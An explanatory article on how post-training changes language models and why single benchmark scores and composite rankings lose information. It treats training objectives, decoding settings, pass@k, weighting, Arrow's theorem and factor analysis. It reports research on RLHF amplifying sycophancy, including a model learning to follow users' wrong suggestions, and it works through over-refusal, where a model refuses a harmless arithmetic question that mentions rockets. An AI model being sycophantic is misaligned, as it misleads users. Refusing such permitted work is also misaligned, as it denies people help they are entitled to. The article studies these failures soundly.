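# Why no single benchmark score captures what post-training does to a language model, and how comparisons depend on the evaluation settings

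## What post-training aims at and what a reported score is made of

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software uses these probabilities to produce an answer by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers build such a model in two phases. In pretraining, they fit it to an enormous body of text until it predicts the next token well. The resulting base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model behaves. Developers use it to make the model follow instructions, suit its users, reason correctly and avoid harm, ideally without giving the same answer every time.

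Developers usually report the outcome of post-training as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for marking the answers. A single score can be a poor summary because one round of training may improve the model in one respect and worsen it in another. The score also depends on the evaluation settings, which include the prompt, the rules for picking tokens, the software, and whoever or whatever marks the answers. The evidence below is grouped into mathematical arguments, statistics across many models, before-and-after training experiments, repeat evaluations with one setting changed, and events on public leaderboards and in model releases.

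In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published a whole pipeline of this sort, with the data and the intermediate models. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, added two shorter phases on selected material, and then ran three rounds of post-training. For their larger reasoning model, the phases before post-training took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. The phases overlap somewhat, because they deliberately mixed instructions and written-out reasoning into the data before post-training began. Each round starts from the model the previous round produced, so "base model" below means the model a given round starts from, and an "update" is one such round, judged by comparing the model before and after it.

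### The training signals

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses. Each example pairs a prompt with a good response, such as "What is the capital of France?" with "The capital of France is Paris." Training raises the probability of each response token, given the prompt and the tokens before it, by lowering $-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$, where $\pi$ is the model, $q$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the response's $t$-th token. This objective gives no credit to other wordings, even equally good ones, unless they also appear among the examples.

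Preference tuning uses judgements of which of two answers is better. The data come as triplets, which *WildTrace* (2026) describes as a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. For "Explain inflation to a child", the preferred answer might be a story about the price of sweets and the rejected one a textbook definition. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a second model, the reward model, to predict such judgements, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), as *Large Language Models* (2026) explains, needs neither the reward model nor the reinforcement learning loop. It lowers this quantity directly:

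$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid q)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid q)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid q)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base model, $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected answers, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how heavily departures from the base model count. The loss compares how much each answer's probability has changed from the base model, and it falls when the preferred answer gains relative to the rejected one. Because only this gap matters, the loss can fall even when both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability shrinks by a larger factor.

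Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judgement with a program. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method under that name and applied it to tasks including GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. For GSM8K, the program compares the last number in the model's answer with the answer key. The reward is 10 for a match and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point.

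Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to turn rewards into changes in the model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula. The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO gives each answer a weight by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The weight determines how strongly training pushes that answer's probability up or down. With four answers and rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the rewards don't push any answer's probability up or down.

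### Five goals and how evaluators measure them

The usual tests of instruction following use only constraints that a program can check. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built the best-known one, IFEval, which has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, such as "answer with at least 300 words" or "use capital letters only". IFEval has several scores. Prompt-level accuracy counts a prompt as passed only if the answer meets every constraint in it, while instruction-level accuracy counts each constraint separately. Strict marking checks the answer unchanged, while loose marking also checks versions without the first line, without the last line and without asterisks for emphasis, and accepts a pass on any of them. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, added IFBench, with 58 new constraints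 and 300 prompts, to test whether the skill carries over to constraints outside IFEval's list. Such checkers can also supply the reward in RLVR. In *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), an answer gets a reward of 1 if the IFEval checker passes all its constraints and 0 otherwise, so nearly the same program can provide both the training signal and the later test score.

Preference fit means how well the answers suit the people who ask. The common measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which an evaluator prefers one model's answer to another's. The evaluator may be a person or another language model, called an LLM judge. AlpacaEval 2, which Lambert and colleagues use, compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo and adjusts for length so that answers do not win merely by being longer. A win rate is therefore always relative to the opponent, and its meaning changes if the opponent does.

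Reasoning correctness is simpler to state. Its usual measure is pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct.

Output diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from each other. Some measures use embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) subtract the average similarity between all pairs of answers from 1, so identical embeddings give 0. They also compute the Vendi score, which converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers, from 1 up to the number sampled. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) instead count distinct answers. They treat two answers as the same if someone who had read the first would gain nothing from the second, as with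 two stories that share a plot but have different character names. They trained a classifier on human judgments of this kind and use it to group ten sampled answers. Embedding distance takes less work to compute, but it can count a paraphrase as variety and miss a small change of wording that alters the content.

Measuring safety requires both the share of harmful requests that a model answers and the share of harmless requests that it declines, known as over-refusal. A model that refused everything would do perfectly on the first measure but be useless. XSTest, one of six safety benchmarks in the Tülu 3 suite, covers both with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that look alarming, such as questions that use a violent word in an innocent sense. Lambert and colleagues report plain accuracy over all 450 prompts, so two opposite failures get fairly similar scores: 44% for a model that refuses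 every prompt and 56% for one that answers every prompt.

### A score as an average

Most of these measures share one form. Take a test item $x$, turn it into a prompt $w(x)$, let the model $\pi$ produce an answer $y$ under decoding settings $d$ (the rules for picking each token), and let an evaluator $g$ mark it. The score is the average over the $N$ items of the mark to be expected:

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid w(x),\,d)}\left[g(x,y)\right]$$

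Somebody has to fill in every part of this, and the Tülu 3 suite shows how much the choices vary even within one laboratory.

- The items, and how to weight them. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, Lambert and colleagues average within each subject first, so a subject with few questions counts as much as one with many.
- The prompt wording. GSM8K questions arrive with eight worked examples; IFEval prompts arrive with none.
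- The decoding settings. Most tests take the likeliest token at every step, but the coding tests draw at random.
- The number of answers per item, because nobody can compute the expectation exactly and everyone estimates it from samples.
- The software that runs the model and cuts its output into answers.
- The evaluator. For competition mathematics the marking program looks for the final answer in three different ways before giving up.

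The formula must be extended in two cases. For a win rate, $g$ must also take the rival answer as input. For diversity, $g$ must take a set of answers to the same prompt, since diversity can't be measured from a single answer.

An estimated score also contains noise from two sources. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls them data noise, which comes from sampling the questions, and prediction noise, which comes from sampling the model's answers. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) writes the variance of the score as the sum of a data term and a prediction term, divided by the number of questions. Sampling $K$ answers per question divides the prediction term by $K$ and leaves the data term unchanged. In his example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so prediction noise makes up two thirds of the variance with one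 answer per question. Sampling a second answer cuts the original variance by a third, and sampling more can never cut it by more than two thirds.

The wording $w$ includes the chat template, which users never see. It consists of the special tokens and layout that mark user and assistant turns for a particular model. The template printed in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) opens every turn with a marker and a role name and closes it with another marker. An empty pair of "thinking" tags before the answer switches the model to replying without written-out reasoning, so the template also affects how the model answers. Raw base models usually lack such a format, and evaluators have customarily shown them several solved examples to continue, as Lambert recounts in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*. This makes it awkward to compare a model before and after post-training,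 because a shared prompt may suit only one of the two versions, while giving each version a suitable prompt changes the prompt as well as the model.

### Temperature, top-p and seeds

Suppose a model is given this word problem: "A fireworks shop packs 84 rockets into boxes of 6 and sells each box for £5. How much does it take if every box sells?" The answer is £70. The model has written "The shop takes £", and there are only three possible next tokens: "70" with probability 0.6, "84" with 0.3 and "14" with 0.1.

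Temperature, $T$, sharpens or flattens these probabilities. The software raises each one to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, it squares probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, then divides each by their sum, 0.46. By convention, temperature 0 means greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Top-p then keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least $p$, drops the others and rescales again.

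| Setting | "70" | "84" | "14" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Temperature 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0 |

The last row uses the settings that Karouzos and colleagues chose. Temperature and top-p interact. At temperature 1, a top-p of 0.95 would keep all three tokens, because the first two have a combined probability of only 0.90. At temperature 0.6, the first two reach 0.96, so "14" is dropped. A third decoding setting, the length limit, can matter more than either if it cuts off an answer before the final number.

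Lowering the temperature helps when the right token is already the most likely one and hurts when it isn't. If "70" had been the token with probability 0.3, greedy decoding would have cut the chance of a right answer from 30% to zero. Miller shows the effect on a whole test, using true-or-false questions on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1. At temperature 1, the expected score is 67%. At temperature 0, the same model scores 75%, because it always gets a question right if its chance was above one half and always gets it wrong if its chance was below. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to make results steadier.

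At any temperature above 0, which tokens a model samples depends on random numbers, which software generates from a starting value called the seed. Using the same seed with the same software and hardware should reproduce the same answers, but the score from that run may still be high by chance.

### One attempt or several

Pass@1 has a companion, pass@k: the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, an evaluator samples $n$ answers to a question, with $n$ no smaller than $k$, counts the $c$ correct ones and computes

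$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

and then averages over questions. The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With 3 correct out of 10, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 0.92. The tempting shortcut, $1-(1-0.3)^5$, gives 0.83, and Lambert warns that it is biased when the success rate comes from a small sample.

Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@5 scores. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both measures, while one that solves every problem half the time scores 50% on pass@1 and 97% on pass@5. Pass@1 matters to a user who reads one answer, and pass@k matters more when something, such as a test suite for code, can pick out the correct answer from a batch.

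### One question through all five measures

The fireworks problem could also include the instruction "Answer in exactly three bullet points and use no commas." Both constraints are on IFEval's list. A model might open with "Sure, here is the working:" and then give three bullets, "84 rockets in boxes of 6 make 14 boxes", "14 boxes at £5 each make £70" and "The shop takes £70".

This answer fails strict marking because of the comma after "Sure", but passes loose marking because the checker also tests the text without its first line. It scores 1 on correctness because the last number is 70. If the final bullet had read "The shop takes £70 for all 14 boxes", a program that extracts the last number would have found 14 and marked a correct answer wrong.

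The bulleted answer's win rate depends on the opponent and the evaluator. If the opponent is a friendly paragraph that explains the division and also arrives at £70, an evaluator who cares about the requested format will pick the bullets, and one who cares about explanation may well pick the paragraph. Measuring diversity requires more answers. If sixteen samples all come out like this one, the embedding distance is close to 0 and the count of distinct answers is 1, which is the worst possible result. Giving the same answer every time is hardly a fault in arithmetic, but it would be one if the request had been for a riddle. If one sample said £80 instead of £70, the embeddings would probably barely move, even though the sample would give a different answer.

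The question asks for nothing harmful, so the only safety failure it can detect is over-refusal, and the model passes by answering. A more cautious model might respond to the word "rockets" with "I cannot help with questions about explosives." That reply fails on correctness and counts as an over-refusal. But it contains no commas, so it meets one of the two constraints and scores 50% under strict instruction-level marking, the same as the helpful answer. Three bullets without commas, ending in £80, would score 100%.

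## Mathematical reasons why one number loses information

A single score would lose little information if the qualities that post-training targets always rose or fell together. Whether they do depends largely on which qualities occur together in the base model's answers, as a short calculation shows.

### Training on one reward

Take one prompt, and let $p_0(y)$ be the probability that the base model gives answer $y$. In an idealised form of training with a reward $r(y)$, each answer's probability changes by a factor of $e^{t\,r(y)}$, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1 again:

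$$p_t(y)=\frac{p_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}}{Z_t},\qquad Z_t=\sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}$$

Here $t$ measures how hard training pushes, and $t=0$ gives back the base model. This distribution maximizes a standard objective, the average reward minus $1/t$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model, which measures how far the probabilities have moved. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. For any candidate distribution, the objective equals a constant minus $1/t$ times the candidate's KL divergence from $p_t$, which is zero only when the two are identical. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. DPO is also based on it, with $\beta$ equal to $1/t$.

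Now let $g(y)$ be any other property of an answer, such as whether it follows the requested format. The derivative of $\log Z_t$ is the average reward, so $\log p_t(y)$ changes at the rate $r(y)-\mathbb{E}_t[r]$. An answer therefore gains probability when its reward is above the current average. The average of $g$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathbb{E}_t[g]=\sum_y g(y)\,p_t(y)\big(r(y)-\mathbb{E}_t[r]\big)=\mathbb{E}_t[g\,r]-\mathbb{E}_t[g]\,\mathbb{E}_t[r]=\mathrm{Cov}_t(g,r)$$

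The average of $g$ rises if answers with a high $g$ tend to earn above-average rewards, falls if they tend to earn below-average rewards, and stays the same if $g$ and the reward are uncorrelated. When $g=r$, the covariance is the variance of the reward, which is never negative, so the average reward cannot fall, but the averages of other measures can.

Suppose two base models, A and B, each give four types of answer. Training rewards a correct answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0, and continues until $e^t=4$. Entropy, in the last row, measures how evenly the probability is spread over the types, from 0 bits when one type has all of it to 2 bits when all four are equally likely.

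| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, follows format | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Correct, ignores format | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Wrong, follows format | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Wrong, ignores format | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| **Correctness** | 50% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| **Format following** | 40% | 28% | 40% | 52% |
| **Entropy (bits)** | 1.85 | 1.49 | 1.85 | 1.64 |

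For model A, multiplying the two correct types by 4 gives 0.4 and 1.6, the wrong types stay at 0.3 and 0.2, and dividing all four values by their total of 2.5 gives the second column. The initial covariance is $0.10-0.40\times0.50=-0.10$. It is negative because only one in five of A's correct answers follows the format, compared with three in five of its wrong ones. Training leaves both proportions unchanged but increases the share of correct answers, so format following falls towards 20%. In model B the proportions are reversed, so the covariance starts at +0.10 and format following rises.

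Before training, A and B have the same correctness, format following and entropy. Even a full list of the base model's separate scores would therefore not have been enough to predict whether format following would rise or fall. Predicting that requires counting how often an answer is both correct and in the required format.

Entropy falls in both models here, but it doesn't have to. If a model gives one right answer with probability 0.2 and one wrong answer with probability 0.8, the same push makes them equally likely and raises entropy from 0.72 bits to 1. Finding out whether real training reduces variety takes experiments, which a later section covers.

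### From the idealised model to real training

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this argument to explain sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. The paper also shows that the change over a whole run is exactly $\mathrm{Cov}_0(g,e^{t r})/Z_t$. For small $t$, this is roughly $t$ times the covariance of $g$ and $r$ in the base model. For larger $t$, the same reward can change $g$ in the opposite direction, because the exponential gives increasing weight to the few answers with the highest rewards. Suppose half of the base model's answers use bullet points. Every answer without bullets gets a reward of 1, while nine in ten answers with bullets get 0 and the tenth gets 3. Bulleted answers have a lower average reward, so their share falls at first, to 46% at $e^t=2$, but it rises to 65% by $e^t=4$.

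A similar effect appears without training. Shapira and colleagues show that drawing $N$ answers from the base model and keeping the one with the highest reward shifts the average of $g$ by $N$ times the covariance between $g$ and $u^{N-1}$, where $u$ is the answer's reward quantile.

Real training need not follow the exponential formula, and Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) do not assume it in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They define $\omega$ as each answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average of $g$ changes by exactly $\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,g)$, provided that $g$ depends only on the text and the step introduces no answers that had zero probability before. This is the Price equation from biology, which describes how selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next.

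To test it, they trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic with four options and rewarded only correct answers. The prompts included a suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. After 100 updates, the models whose suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. Following a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, so the habit correlated with reward even though it wasn't rewarded directly. The summed covariances closely matched the measured change. This supports the accounting but doesn't provide a way to forecast the change, because $\omega$ can't be computed until the updated model exists.

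Forecasting is harder because a model uses the same parameters for every prompt. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) expresses the rate of change of an answer's log-probability as an average over all the training prompts. Each prompt contributes the covariance between its rewards and a kernel, which measures how much a step towards one answer also raises the probability of another. Rewarding tidy arithmetic could therefore change how the model writes a letter of condolence, and samples from the letter prompt alone would not predict the change. *PoEM* (2026) proposes approximating the trained model in advance from models already trained on other rewards. It would be most useful for predicting effects that the reward doesn't measure, but nobody has yet tested it on unintended effects.

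### Weights and Pareto comparisons

Whether the update improved model A depends on how much weight format following gets. A composite score sets that weight in a weighted average, $\sum_i w_i s_i$, where $s_i$ is the score on measure $i$ and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1.

| | Correctness | Format following | Equal weights | Weights 0.2 and 0.8 | Equal weights, format rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
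| A before | 50 | 40 | 45 | **42** | **62.5** |
| A after | 80 | 28 | **54** | 38.4 | 47.5 |

The trained model scores higher whenever correctness has a weight above 0.29. The last column keeps the weights equal but rescales the format scores, as a leaderboard might, so that the worst entrant gets 0 and the best gets 100. If entrants range from 25% to 45%, 40% becomes 75 and 28% becomes 15. This multiplies every difference in format following by five, which affects the ranking as much as giving format following five times the weight.

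A Pareto comparison needs neither weights nor a common scale. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Model B after training dominates its earlier version on correctness and format following, so its weighted score is higher for any positive weights. If entropy is added as a third measure, with higher values counted as better, neither version dominates, because entropy fell from 1.85 to 1.64 bits. Dominance becomes less common as measures are added, and when neither model dominates, a Pareto comparison can't rank them.

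Ranking models by a weighted average can also rule out a good compromise. Suppose three models score 100 and 0, 0 and 100, and 45 and 45 on two measures. Each model beats each of the others on one measure, but no choice of weights puts the balanced model first, because it always averages 45 and one of the other two always averages at least 50.

The effect of the weights varies in practice. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) applied 10,000 random sets of weights to 4,576 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks. The top model changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. When the weights were kept close to equal, the top model changed in 12% of the draws. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH, the leaderboard's mathematics test.

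By contrast, in *StoreBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that run an online shop, the top four and the last of seven models kept their ranks under three weightings. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 models as stand-ins for survey respondents, found a correlation of 0.99 between the rankings under its default weights and under equal weights, but 0.50 when it kept only two components. Sha and Zhao likewise found that the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the choice of weights. A small change in a measure's weight may therefore matter less than whether the index includes that measure.

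They also prove that if two standardised scores have correlation $\rho$, no composite with positive weights can correlate with both of them above $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, the value that equal weights achieve. Among 188 mostly well-known models, MATH and a reasoning test called MuSR had a correlation of −0.64, which gives a limit of 0.42. Across all 4,576 models, the correlation was about +0.5, which gives a limit of 0.87. How much information a composite loses therefore depends on which models are being compared.

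### What a benchmark point is worth

A weighted average also treats a point as worth the same everywhere on a measure's scale. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that there is little reason to believe this. Someone who answers six out of ten questions correctly is probably better at maths than someone who answers four, but hardly 50% better. The scores are better evidence of who is ahead than of by how much, unlike temperatures in Celsius, where each extra degree is the same increase in heat. For an autopilot, almost all the value may lie in the last fraction of a percent of reliability, while in scientific discovery even a low success rate could be worth a great deal.

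Statistical models can supply a unit, but the unit depends on their assumptions. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, assumes that a language model's score follows an S-shaped logistic curve as its ability rises. On the standard curve, raising a score from 88% to 98% takes nearly five times as much extra ability as raising it from 50% to 60%. Other curves can fit the data equally well and would give different distances. Lewis thinks the choice of curve makes little difference to the index's broad picture, since the index values correlate at about 0.97 with plain ranks. He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape. Even a perfect scale of this kind would measure how readily a model answers test questions, which may not be proportional to the ability people care about.

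The choice of unit can change which model has the higher average score. Suppose one model scores 98% and 50% on two benchmarks, and another scores 88% and 62%. The second model has the higher plain average, 75% to 74%. If the scores are converted to log-odds, the natural unit of the logistic curve, before averaging, the first model is ahead, 1.95 to 1.24. The conversion doesn't change which model scores higher on each benchmark.

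### Benchmarks as elections

One way round the problem of units is to discard the scores and keep only each benchmark's ranking of the models. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat this as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. They apply Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result from 1950 about voting. No rule that turns task rankings into an overall ranking can meet all four of these conditions:

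- Non-dictatorship: no single task always fixes the overall order.
- Pareto efficiency: a model that beats another on every task also finishes above it overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two models depends only on how they compare with each other on each task, so adding a third model cannot change it.
- Universality: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings, with at least three tasks and three models.

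Leaderboards such as Stanford's HELM have used the mean win rate, which is how often a model outscores a rival, averaged over rivals and tasks. This measure violates the independence condition, as Zhang and Hardt show with a nine-task example.

| Tasks | Best to worst | After model W joins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 5 to 7 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 8 and 9 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

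At first X and Y tie with ten wins each, and Z has seven. Adding W gives Y 19 wins, X 16 and Z nine. (The paper prints 17 for X, which gives the same order.) W loses to Y on every task, yet adding it puts Y ahead of X. Deciding each pair by majority doesn't produce a ranking, because X beats Y on six tasks, Y beats Z on seven and Z beats X on five.

The theorem does not apply to averages of scores, because averages use the sizes of the gaps between models, and adding a model does not change the other models' averages. But averages depend on the units in which each task is scored. To test how much this affects rankings, Zhang and Hardt replaced a share of the correct labels in each task with random ones, which on average shrinks the gaps between models without changing their order. They then searched for the combination of noise levels across tasks that changed the overall ranking most. On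 the six tasks of an earlier Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked the models very differently, the worst combination reversed the order of 54% of all pairs of models. On SuperGLUE, whose tasks mostly rank models similarly, it reversed 12%. Across the benchmarks they studied, the correlation between disagreement among tasks and this sensitivity was 0.96.

Shrinking the gaps on a task is arithmetically the same as lowering its weight. The experiment is therefore a search for the weights that most disrupt the ranking, with some tasks counting for a hundredth as much as others, or less. It shows how far a ranking could move, which is much further than it moves under reasonable weights. The changes are "irrelevant" only if there was no reason for the original weights.

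Other work has found a benefit to using diverse benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well a ranking of AI agents would hold up on new tasks and benchmarks of the same general kind. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The two findings are compatible. Diversity makes an average a steadier estimate of performance across the whole range of tasks, because a model's advantages on individual benchmarks tend to cancel out, but it also leaves more room for different weights to produce different rankings.

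*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) responds to the impossibility result by rejecting universality, because real measures don't produce every conceivable combination of rankings. When the rankings follow certain patterns, majority voting meets the other three conditions. One such pattern is single-peakedness, where the models can be lined up, say from small to large, so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of measures, this rules out circular rankings.

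They tested the idea on HELM's results for the 57 subjects of MMLU, treating the measures as voters. Over thousands of combinations of models and measures, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. It always did so with three measures of accuracy, and did so in 81% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Majority voting thus avoids the impossibility mainly when the measures agree, which is also when a single number loses the least information. When no consistent ranking exists, they suggest looking for a model that beats every other, and reporting a shortlist if there is none.

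Adding an irrelevant model can change how the mean win rate ranks the others, but the mean win rate is harder to game than the plain average. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of the 24 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard a developer would have to train on to move a model to the top. For the median model, it was 22 tasks under the mean win rate and 13 under the plain average.

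### A buyer who knows their weights

Much of this trouble goes away for a buyer who can state what they want. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that combine only rankings, but a buyer can also say how much each point is worth. If they value a correct answer at £2 and a properly formatted one at £1, then 100 answers from model A are worth £140 before training and £188 after. The trained model is the better choice for them, and this one number is enough to decide. The buyer may not need exact weights. The trained model stays ahead until correct formatting is worth two and a half times as much as correctness, so it is enough to know that correctness matters more to them.

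The unit problem is also smaller when the score counts something the buyer pays for, such as resolved customer queries. If a firm gets 10,000 queries a month and the test resembles them, each additional percentage point means 100 more resolved queries a month, whatever the starting score. Points on a score meant to indicate general reasoning ability can't be converted this way.

Stating the weights doesn't help if the published scores lack the information the buyer needs. Suppose a program reads the answers, so an answer is useful only if it is both correct and properly formatted. Models A and B each score 50% on correctness and 40% on formatting, so their weighted averages are equal whatever the weights. But only 10% of A's answers are usable, compared with 30% of B's. The buyer can still use a single number, the share of usable answers, but has to compute it from the individual answers.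 Weights are also a poor way to express a hard limit, such as a maximum rate of harmful replies, because a high enough score elsewhere can make up for breaking it.

The objection therefore holds for one buyer making one choice with the right data, but it is much weaker for a developer who publishes a single score for everybody. An equal-weight score of 54 could come from 80 and 28, from 54 and 54, or from 28 and 80, and a reader who would weight the two scores differently cannot tell which.

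## Statistics across many models: how much a single general score explains

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which reduces that ambiguity because a reader can roughly infer the separate scores from the average. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks by rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks rank models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when the orders are reversed. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

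### Components and factors

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises this agreement for a whole table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It puts the columns on a common scale and finds the weighted sum of them that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first component, and its share of the total variance measures how much of the table a single number per model can reproduce. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most of what is left. If all $p$ benchmarks had the same positive correlation $r$ with one another, the first component would be proportional to their plain average, and its share would be

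$$\frac{1+(p-1)\,r}{p}$$

Twelve unrelated benchmarks would give 8%, and twelve with correlations of 0.79 would give 81%.

Factor analysis assumes that each score is a weighted sum of a few hidden factors, which several benchmarks share, plus a part unique to that benchmark, which includes noise. Researchers often report a factor's share of the common variance, which leaves out the unique parts, so the figure isn't directly comparable with a component's share of total variance. If they fit only one factor, that share is 100% whatever the data. To decide how many factors or components to keep, many researchers use parallel analysis, which keeps only those larger than a same-shaped table of random numbers would produce.

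In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounted for about half the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly similar in size. The second component was of only borderline statistical significance. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model works as an agent, such as by operating a computer, and negative weights to vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, an advanced maths benchmark. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five with the lowest all came from OpenAI.

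### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Few models take the same set of tests, so a plain average would depend on which ones each model happened to take. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to get round this. The S-shaped curve that the index assumes gives model $m$ this score on benchmark $b$:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

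Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If $\alpha_b$ is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 12%.

The fitting procedure adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible pairs. This can be enough because two models with no benchmark in common can be compared through a third model that shares a benchmark with each. Only the differences between capability and difficulty affect the predictions, so the data do not determine the zero point or the unit. Ho and colleagues fixed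 both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results per model and rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability is not really a single number, but they estimate it as one. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the estimate's average $R^2$, the share of variance that a prediction accounts for, was 0.81. They also used it to predict models' time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The $R^2$ was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. Combining many scores therefore predicted time horizons better than most of the individual scores did, which is probably the best argument for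 a single number.

Some of the remaining errors were systematic. Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity.

### Why estimates of the first component range from 25% to 79%

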